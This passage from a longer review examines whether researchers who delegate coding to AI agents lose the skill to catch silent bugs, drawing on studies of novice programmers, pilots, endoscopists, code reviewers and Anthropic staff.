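Some researchers have tried to keep AI's speed without the loss of understanding. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) randomly assigned 78 novices to three ways of building a web application for choosing courses. One group coded by hand, another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and the third used the same model with an "explanation gate", which blocked AI-written code until the participant's explanation of it passed a check by a second model.

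After participants had worked for up to 90 minutes, Sankaranarayanan took the AI away and put a bug in everyone's code by removing `await` from the calls that saved a course, along with the code that handled failed saves. The application still seemed to work, but a course the user had added could vanish when the page was refreshed. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and repair it. The success rate was 69% for the hand-coders, 23% for those who had used AI freely, and 62% for those who had faced the gate.

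The hand-coders' result is hard to compare with the others. They had met only 42% of the application's requirements, so they probably had less code to search. They had also worked on the application for 88 minutes, compared with 48 for the people with unrestricted AI. Sankaranarayanan confirms that everyone in the two AI groups had a working enrolment function before the bug went in, but doesn't say whether the hand-coders did.

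The comparison between the two AI groups is cleaner because both had finished the application. The gate added about 16 minutes, a modest delay given that it raised the repair rate from 23% to 62%. But its questions always covered how the code handled "state updates", or changes to the information the application tracks, and the bug was a faulty state update. The gate may therefore have drawn attention to the place where the bug would later appear. Researchers don't know beforehand which question will expose a bug. A researcher who is asked "what does this script measure?" might explain the film review experiment well without mentioning padding.

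Other aids give hints or explanations. Yao also describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary ChatGPT interface later got 17% lower grades on exams without AI. A version that gave hints avoided this loss. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a test of Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to code an AI has just written. Programmers answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly with Ivie, against 65.0% with a chatbot. This shows that explanations can help people understand a particular piece of code, but not that explanations make people better at finding bugs elsewhere.

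A lesson in how to use AI may also help. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which brief instruction improved how programming students wrote prompts for learning. The trial also tested the students about six weeks later, but it measured their prompts rather than their ability to program.

The table compares the main results on what people could do afterwards.

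| Study | Participants | AI condition | Comparison | Result with AI, against comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Chat assistant | No AI | Quiz: 50% against 67% |
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 students | ChatGPT | Web search | Recall after two days: 39% against 52% |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Coding agent | Restricted chatbot | Recognising own code: 59% against 96%; extending it: no clear difference |
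| Sankaranarayanan | 52 of 78 novices | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanation gate | Bug repaired: 23% against 62% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Students | Copilot | No Copilot | Comprehension: no clear difference |
| Maier and colleagues | Students in seven studies | Various | No AI | Exam without AI: −0.06 standard deviations |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students, not programming | Any AI tool | No AI | Test after a week: +0.21 standard deviations |

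### How far the results apply to interpretability

The Trio experiment best matches the situation of someone using an interpretability library for the first time. Like the participants, this person knows Python, has to produce a working example, and needs to learn some unfamiliar rules, such as what a layer returns. Someone who lets an agent handle this will probably learn less about the library that day.

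The effects over a year are less clear. A newcomer who delegates the first script may meet the same ideas again in later ones and catch up, or may keep delegating and fall further behind. Bergh and Vassar's two-day follow-up is too short to show which happens, and the courses that Maier and colleagues analyzed involved different habits of AI use.

These experiments also used models well behind current ones. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because users no longer have to compose questions or paste code. But current agents can also give better explanations to people who ask for them. The difference in learning between people who ask and people who don't may therefore grow, though none of these experiments tests that.

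The most important limitation of these experiments is that none tested whether people would come to doubt a plot that looks right. People answering a quiz question about a bug already know there is something to find, and Sankaranarayanan's participants knew that courses were disappearing. The difference in Trio quiz scores happens to be about as large as the fall in the detection rate in the earlier invented example, but quiz scores don't measure how often people detect bugs.

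The experiments also tested people on a library, topic or freshly written program that was new to them, so they don't directly show whether the skill of a researcher who spent five years debugging probes by hand would fade after a few years of delegation.

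## Skill loss among pilots, doctors and other experts who use automation

Since the early 1900s, psychologists have measured how skills fade, usually by training people on a task, keeping them away from it for a while, and testing them again. Few of those tasks resemble debugging. Pilots and doctors who use automation are closer to researchers who delegate code to AI, because they stay in the job but do less of one part of it themselves.

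### How fast unused skills fade

The best-known estimates of skill loss come from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues of 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023) summarises its findings in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. People retested within a day had lost almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations of performance), while those retested after a year or more without practice had lost 1.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average when training ended would by then score lower than about 92% of the newly trained group.

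The average loss was 1.15 on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 on physical tasks, which require strength or coordination. This suggests that debugging skill would fade faster than the ability to type. But the cognitive tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, and about half of all the results came from gaps of a week or less. Only 2% came from gaps of more than a year, so the figure of 1.40 is based on a handful of results.

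Skill at work-related tasks may fade less. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of training relevant to organisations, found an average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. Tatel's meta-analysis was much larger, with 1,352 results from 457 sources, but covered only skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy on these fell by about 0.08 standard deviations per month, and after one to two and a half years people had lost everything they had gained in training. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after their certification.

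An experienced researcher would probably lose less than these participants did. Retention studies usually test people who have only just learned a task, and Tatel notes that few people practise long enough during training for a skill to become automatic. Someone who debugged probes every week for five years has had far more practice. Heavy delegation is also recent, so few researchers can have gone two years without writing any code.

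### Hand-flying and keeping track of the flight

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well pilots could fly without it. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with various parts of the automation turned off.

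The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well, although only 2 of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the flight automation off. While approaching the airport area by hand, using only the basic instruments, they strayed off course on 1 of 48 assignments and missed an assigned speed on 7 of 48. On autopilot, they missed an assigned speed on 4 of 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

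The pilots did worse at navigation. An onboard computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves to the next step of the route automatically. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. All but one tuned the equipment correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how it worked, but they made mistakes in following the procedure. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. The equivalent for a researcher would be to remember Python but stop keeping track of what each dimension of an array contains.

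Without telling the pilots, Casner and colleagues also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. This part of the study most resembles catching silent bugs, because the pilots had to realise for themselves that a reading was wrong. When an altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But only 69% compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 75% followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, including all five who didn't compare altimeters. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling readings in training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. The pilots were better at noticing a problem than at investigating it, much like a researcher who finds a histogram odd but doesn't open the script.

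Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the study can't show whether they had lost skill, or how much. It does offer indirect evidence. An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more frequently tended to make more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that the weaker pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer handled it. However, easily distracted people might make more errors regardless of their history with automation, and 16 pilots is a small sample for a correlation.

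A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues describe, did have a baseline. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months, and tested them again. Hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, while cognitive skills such as recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations deteriorated significantly. Cognitive skills were the more fragile in both studies, though Mengelkoch's pilots had stopped flying altogether and Casner's had not.

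### Endoscopists with and without AI

Evidence about AI's effect on experts' skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a flexible camera. The endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

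*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared detection rates for adenomas, a type of precancerous polyp, at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced a polyp-detecting AI system in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, the date of each examination determined whether they used it, and they still did about half their examinations without it. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

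A lower detection rate may not mean that the endoscopists missed more adenomas, because nobody knows how many the patients had. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were over 60, but they didn't adjust for workload and had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking. The two centres that started with the highest rates also had the largest drops. This could be regression to the mean, since an ordinary quarter tends to follow an unusually good one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as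 another possible explanation.

Even if the endoscopists did miss more adenomas, lack of practice is probably not the reason. They had almost 28 years of experience on average and still worked without AI about half the time, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and cite two earlier experiments that fit this explanation. In one, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

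van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter about the study, propose "skill reallocation" instead. Endoscopists who can rely on the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure whether this improved. In their reply to the critics, they described their own work as hypothesis-generating.

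A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had 13 endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the percentage of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is related to the one used in the other study but less well validated, so the percentages in the table can be compared within each row but not between the two studies.

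| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on AI-free days) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

The experienced Norwegian endoscopists did about as well afterwards as before. Their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% CI 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely in this group, though a smaller one is possible. The results for the inexperienced endoscopists are harder to interpret, because they kept gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

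Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If people watch less carefully because they are used to help, they may recover once they know it is gone for good.

A third study fits this explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline over three years, and endoscopists who had started with high rates kept them. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described this as reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. Endoscopists could also have improved for other reasons over three years. Together, the three studies give little support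 to the idea that AI quickly destroys an expert's ability to detect adenomas. None of them tested whether years of working only with AI would do so.

### Aided performance and unnoticed decline

People can become worse at working alone while their results with automation improve. The inexperienced Norwegians found more polyps with AI than they had before. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The 80.5% figure is for radiologists and AI together, so it doesn't show how well those radiologists would do alone. The combined result matters most to patients, and a loss of unaided skill harms them only when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

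The same applies to silent bugs. Suppose a researcher used to catch 70% of them. An AI reviewer now catches 80%, and the researcher, who is out of practice, catches 30% of those that remain. Together they catch 86%, which is better than before. With undiminished skill, however, the researcher would have caught 70% of the remainder, for a total of 94%. The loss of skill more than doubles the share of bugs that get through, from 6% to 14%, even though the overall result has improved. (This assumes that the bugs the AI misses are no harder for a person to find than the others, which is optimistic.)

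Sometimes a lost skill stops mattering. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Within 15 to 20 years, the technology had advanced enough for surgeons to deal with many of those complications without opening it. Human debugging skill could also stop mattering if agents learn to find the bugs they now miss.

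When experts work with automation, good combined results make a decline in their own skill hard to notice. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that AI assistance speeds up skill decay without the user being aware of it. Their paper is theoretical, and they note that little research exists on how AI assistants affect people's cognitive skills. The concern is plausible because a person who always works with a tool never sees how they would do without it.

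A loss of skill may then become apparent only when the tool is unavailable. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Lenharo also reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey shows that physicians know about the risk, but not that they can tell when they have lost skills. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people how well they expect to do without the tool and then test them. Neither Casner and colleagues nor Budzyń and colleagues did this.

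### How quickly skill returns

Lost skill usually comes back faster than it first developed. Tatel describes early psychologists who tested this on themselves. One, Swift, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another returned to the typewriter after 25 years and again after 50, by then aged over 80. They performed worse at first than when they had stopped, but relearned the skill in less time than it had taken to learn.

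If debugging is similar, veterans who have delegated for two years could recover much of their ability in a fairly short spell of hand-coding, but newcomers who have always delegated have no earlier ability to recover. Relearning can be difficult, though. Tatel cites research in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore what soldiers had forgotten about operating a gunner's position or a missile launcher in a tank.

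Typists also see their mistakes on the page, whereas a researcher who returns to hand-coding may write a silent bug and never find out. Looking for planted bugs in scripts would be better practice, because someone can tell the researcher afterwards which ones they missed. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly work or train in simulations with the AI switched off, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. They also suggest keeping separate records of doctors' performance with and without AI. A research group could do the same with a few planted bugs every quarter, which would also reveal any decline nobody had noticed.

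### How catching interpretability bugs compares

Finding a silent bug is almost entirely cognitive work, so it resembles navigating more than hand-flying. This suggests that the skill fades faster than hand-flying does. Aviation rules reflect this difference in how quickly skills fade. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots who haven't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight if they take no passengers, but they may not fly on instruments after more than six months of inactivity.

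Researchers also get less feedback on their mistakes than pilots or endoscopists do. The pilots who followed the faulty altimeter set off an alert once they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Endoscopists seldom learn at once about an adenoma they missed, but a laboratory can examine the growths they remove. A researcher who accepts a false result may not find out for years. With so little feedback, people have few chances to correct their habits and little reason to suspect that their skills have declined.

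The comparison is less certain for the rarity of errors, because nobody knows how common silent bugs are. They may be nearly as common per script as adenomas are per patient, but researchers look at far fewer scripts. Each Polish endoscopist found adenomas in an average of about 17 patients in the three months after the AI arrived, while the researcher with agents in the earlier invented example has only eight bugs a year to find. If agents improve and make a tenth as many bugs, the researcher will meet one about every 15 months, and the task will be more like waiting for an instrument to fail. This, too, suggests that the skill would fade, although fewer bugs would also do less damage.

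The main reason to expect a smaller loss is that people who delegate still choose experiments, look at plots and argue about what they mean, so they keep practicing how to judge what a result should look like. Tatel cites studies in which occasional practice slowed decay, and others suggesting that even mental rehearsal may help. But Casner's pilots also supervised every flight, and most still made errors when they had to navigate themselves. Supervision may preserve the skill only in people who actively follow what the automation is doing.

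Reading the agent's code could be practice of that kind. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that people instead lose skill when their job changes from producing work to correcting a machine's output, citing translators who now mostly revise machine translations. But the paper does not measure skill, and it acknowledges that repairing a fluent but inaccurate translation can take more care than translating from scratch. Someone who checks a script that carefully, working out what each line selects, does much of what they would do to debug their own. Few researchers have time to do this for every script, so how much skill they keep may depend on how many they still read closely.

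## How well people find errors in code they did not write

A researcher who delegates a script to AI reviews the code instead of writing it. Software companies have long relied on code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before the team adopts it. Reviewers miss many faults even when they are looking for them. In a 1987 experiment by Victor Basili and Richard Selby, professional programmers who read small programs without running them found roughly half of the known faults.

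### Finding defects takes understanding

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 873 programmers. The programmers' main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. But only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned defects, mostly small slips in logic such as a forgotten special case. About twice as many suggested improvements, such as making the code more readable.

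The main difficulty in code review was understanding the change. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, and some admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in unfamiliar code. A reviewer who doesn't understand a script can still comment on its variable names, so a large number of comments is weak evidence that anyone checked the logic.

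*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) also used Microsoft data and reported a similar figure. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability. The figure is not enough to support the title, because the share of comments about defects doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers find, as the blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out. If three of a reviewer's 20 comments identify bugs, the figure is 15% whether the code had three bugs, all of which the reviewer found, or thirty.

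### Familiarity, size, time and checklists

In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review. Most (82%) also said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. These are opinions, but Czerwonka and colleagues found a similar pattern in how programmers rated the comments on their own code. Programmers found only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code. The figure was 67% by the reviewer's third review of the same part and reached the project's long-term average by the fourth.

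Reviewers can therefore become familiar with code quickly, but only if they see it again, and a one-off analysis script never gets a third review. A research group could keep more of this familiarity by having agents make small changes to a pipeline everyone knows, instead of writing a new script for every experiment.

The size of a change seems to matter less in interpretability work, where a script is often a single file. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell as reviews got larger, but the decline was noticeable only at 20 or more files. The number of scripts is more of a problem, because developers already spent about six hours a week on review before agents wrote much code.

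Some practitioners hope that checklists will help. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory built from the causes and effects that people described in blog posts and Reddit threads. According to this theory, rules about what to check make reviewers read more closely and find more, but also slow them down. The theory rests on what practitioners believe, and nobody has yet tested it. Checklists, like automated tests, cover only errors that somebody has already thought of.

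### Subtle bugs in AI-written code

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) sorts the problems that developers attribute to AI-written code into 87 types, from missing imports to wrong algorithms. The types come from 230 code changes that developers said were fixes for an AI's mistake, 299 conversations with ChatGPT, and interviews with 20 people who program with AI, three of them researchers.

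Nineteen of the 20 interviewees described subtle bugs that are hard to spot by simple inspection because the code is valid and looks reasonable. In one code change, a developer fixed a program in which Copilot had called the wrong function, one that existed and had a plausible name. The developer blamed both Copilot and "my poor review skills". In another case, Copilot had sorted the options in a poll alphabetically for no reason. Nearly all the interviewees also recognised some bugs as specific to AI. If agents make mistakes that people seldom make, years of finding one's own mistakes may not fully prepare someone to find an agent's.

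The interviews don't show how often people miss such bugs, since the interviewees could describe only those that someone had found. The same limitation affects the whole taxonomy. It contains five cases of wrong indexing and one of mismatched array dimensions, the two types closest to the bug that selects one text from a batch. Such bugs may be rare, or people may seldom notice them. Wrong algorithms appeared 54 times in the conversations but only seven times in the code changes. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers rarely adopt code whose logic is visibly wrong. Code whose logic is wrong but looks right would be missing from both counts.

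*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers found most kinds of bugs easy to identify, especially syntax errors. The kinds they found hard to diagnose were misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions, and omitted special cases. The padding bug could count as any of these.

### How people read code they believe an AI wrote

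People might compensate by reading AI-written code more carefully. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before AI assistants became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, which let the researchers isolate the label's effect on how people read the code.

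Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, spending an extra 15 seconds, or 60% more, on one 25-line passage. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length. Short jumps are a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so the participants apparently didn't read more closely, although many believed they had been more thorough.

The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues chose not to measure how many each person found. The extra time may have helped people find them. The paper cites an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs, though people may look longer at a line because they have already noticed something odd about it.

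Each label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some switched between the prompt and the code to check whether the code did what the prompt asked. This is a sensible way to catch a missing feature, but it would not reveal the padding bug, because code that takes the last position appears to match a prompt that says "take the last token".

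Suspicion of AI doesn't necessarily lead to better checking. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written repairs for each of four security flaws. Participants tended to choose repairs that made clear how they fixed the flaw. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two, and some switched to that one even though the code hadn't changed.

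### Whether reviewers grow less careful

Complacency would take time to develop, so a single laboratory session may not show it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

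Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust does, but they did not measure the code's quality. The agents received updates during those months, and if their code improved, reviewers should have approved more of it and found less to say. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a second analysis of the same reviewers, found that their comments had not become vaguer, less technical or less likely to ask for a specific change. That fits reviewers who still read carefully but find fewer problems, though reviewers who skim may also write a good comment when they notice a problem.

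Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of the accepted pull requests from AI agents on GitHub had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the usual level for code written by people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 GitHub review conversations, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion when an AI had written the code. The extra discussion could reflect more careful reviewing or more problems in the code.

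Agarwal and colleagues also report that the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The corresponding figure for human-written code was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they don't. A researcher who reads their own agent's script is in the same position as that developer. They know what they wanted the script to do, which helps, but they may also want the result to be true.

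### Reviews and explanations that come with the code

In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency about automation affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't remove it. It appears mainly when people have other tasks competing for their attention, as a researcher running five agents does for most of the day.

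*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that people make when they rely too much on an automated aid. Errors of commission happen when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission happen when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. In a survey for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one respondent worried about errors of omission, saying that reviewers might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

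Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI's code review affects a person's own review. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. Most of the problems made the code harder to maintain, but some were logic errors. The 29 developers carried out 72 reviews. They started some without any earlier review, some with a review by GPT-4, and some with a list of every planted problem, which they believed an AI had written.

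Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly commented on the same parts of the code, while those who started without a review varied much more in where they looked. The AI's review helped people find a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones. Neither the AI's review nor the complete list of issues saved time, because people had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code.

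This experiment shows that an AI review largely determines where people look for bugs, but not that it makes them miss serious bugs they would otherwise have found. If an agent reports that it has checked the data split and the random seeds, the researcher will probably look there too, even if the padding bug is in a line the agent never mentioned.

A fluent explanation could have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real code changes with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each one. The recommendation came alone, with review comments, or with comments and detailed notes on the relevant lines. Participants trusted the most detailed version most, rating it 3.99 out of 5, but they followed the AI's recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when it came with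 comments but no notes. The researchers suggest that the extra detail may have prompted people to question the AI. The agreement rate doesn't measure how often people made mistakes, because following a correct recommendation isn't a mistake.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An agent's statement that it "took the last token of each review" is hard to check without reading the code. If the agent instead prints the 200 tokens it selected, a researcher can check them at a glance. People also rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its answer. Before opening the plot, a researcher could write down how far apart the two groups of reviews should be and what would look suspicious.

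How AI work is displayed can also make people check more. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which a company showed reviewers AI-written corrections alongside the code. The reviewers took longer, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the corrections too. The delay disappeared when the company hid the corrections behind a click.

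### Skill, familiarity and attention

A reviewer can miss a bug because they are not skilled enough, do not know the code well or are not paying close attention. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish similar factors in their theory, and one practitioner they quote complained of "seniors" who were "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". These seniors presumably could have found the bugs if they had read the code carefully.

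An expert can read code attentively and still be unfamiliar with it. Suppose an experienced researcher is reviewing a 400-line script in which one line takes the last position of each review. That line is correct if the code pads short reviews at the beginning, because the last position then always holds a real token, but it is a bug if the padding goes at the end. Someone who wrote the script would probably remember where the padding goes. A reviewer has to realise that it matters and then find the setting, which may be a default that appears nowhere in the script.

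A simple model shows why the detection rate alone can't identify the cause. To find a bug, a reviewer has to look properly at the faulty line, understand what it does in this script, and recognise that this is wrong. If a, f and s are the chances of succeeding at each step, given success at the steps before it, the detection rate is

d = a × f × s

The values in this table are invented.

| Reviewer | Attention (a) | Familiarity (f) | Skill (s) | Detection rate (d) |
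|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the code by hand | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 70% |
| Delegated it, with skill intact | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 48% |
| Wrote it by hand, with eroded skill | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 49% |

The second reviewer is as skilled as the first but finds far fewer bugs, about as few as someone who has lost a good deal of skill. Detection could therefore fall from 70% to about 50%, as in the earlier example, without any loss of expertise.

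An experiment could separate bugs missed through low attention, lack of familiarity with the code, and lack of skill. Reviewers would first get scripts with planted bugs and no warning. *First Come First Served* (2022) used a similar set-up for ordinary software, hiding two bugs in a change to five files without telling participants. The experimenters would then tell reviewers that each script contains a bug, and any bugs found only after this warning would count as missed through low attention. Reviewers would next work through each script line by line until they could explain it, and any further bugs they found would count as missed through lack of familiarity. Lack of skill would account for most of the bugs still missed, and the experiment would have to compare these with the results of researchers who still write their own code.

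Over the years, low attention may also lead to weak skill. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that people learn to review partly by reviewing closely, so those who skim for long enough become less able to review well. The evidence for this again comes from practitioners' accounts.

### Product code and research code

Nearly all of this evidence comes from product code, whose correct behaviour is usually clear. The programs in the 2024 experiment by Tufano and colleagues included a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe, and one of Khojah and colleagues' files converted temperatures. A reviewer can check a temperature converter by looking up that 0 °C is 273.15 K, but there is no reference value for how strongly GPT-2 represents sentiment at layer six. Because reviewers of interpretability code have less to compare the output with, they probably find a smaller share of silent bugs than reviewers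 of product code do.

Researchers who review an agent's code have one advantage over the developers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed. Those developers often struggled to work out why someone had made a change, but a researcher who asked an agent for an experiment already knows its purpose. That knowledge helps most in checking the overall method and least in checking details that the researcher never thought to specify.

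Product code also gets more chances for correction than research code, because colleagues review it and users complain. The peer reviewers of a scientific paper may never look at its code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published papers. One review found a possible error in a paper's code that would have made the paper's core data wrong. The scientist who assessed that review commented that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find this out".

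## What AI researchers report about their own work

If peer reviewers seldom open a paper's code, the researcher who asked an agent to write it may be the only person who checks it. Surveys and first-hand accounts describe how researchers check code that agents write and whether they feel they are getting worse at it. None of the surveys singles out interpretability researchers, but two of the accounts come from people who used agents for interpretability work.

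### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. They preferred to hand over tasks that were boring, self-contained, easy to check or low-stakes. One person said throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude".

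For interpretability, these criteria conflict. The film review script is throwaway code in that it runs only once, but its output is hard to check and could become the main result of a paper. Another employee delegated work that they could "relatively easily sniff-check on correctness". The padded reviews would pass a sniff check because the histogram has the expected two humps. A third compared their growing trust in Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. But a driver who follows bad directions notices on reaching the wrong place, while a researcher may not notice a bug in a script like this one.

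Some employees thought they were learning less. One explained that people who debug a hard problem themselves read a lot of documentation and code that doesn't help solve it but teaches them how the system works, and that they skip this reading when Claude takes them straight to the problem. Anthropic calls the resulting difficulty the "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes the coding skills that people may lose by using Claude too much. Bainbridge described the same irony for plant operators. Some engineers followed something like her remedy and occasionally solved a problem by hand even though they knew Claude could do it.

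Other researchers said the loss of skills didn't matter. One said they were "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer, but thought the skills would come back if they were ever necessary. Another objected that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will one day go back to how it was. A third said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts.

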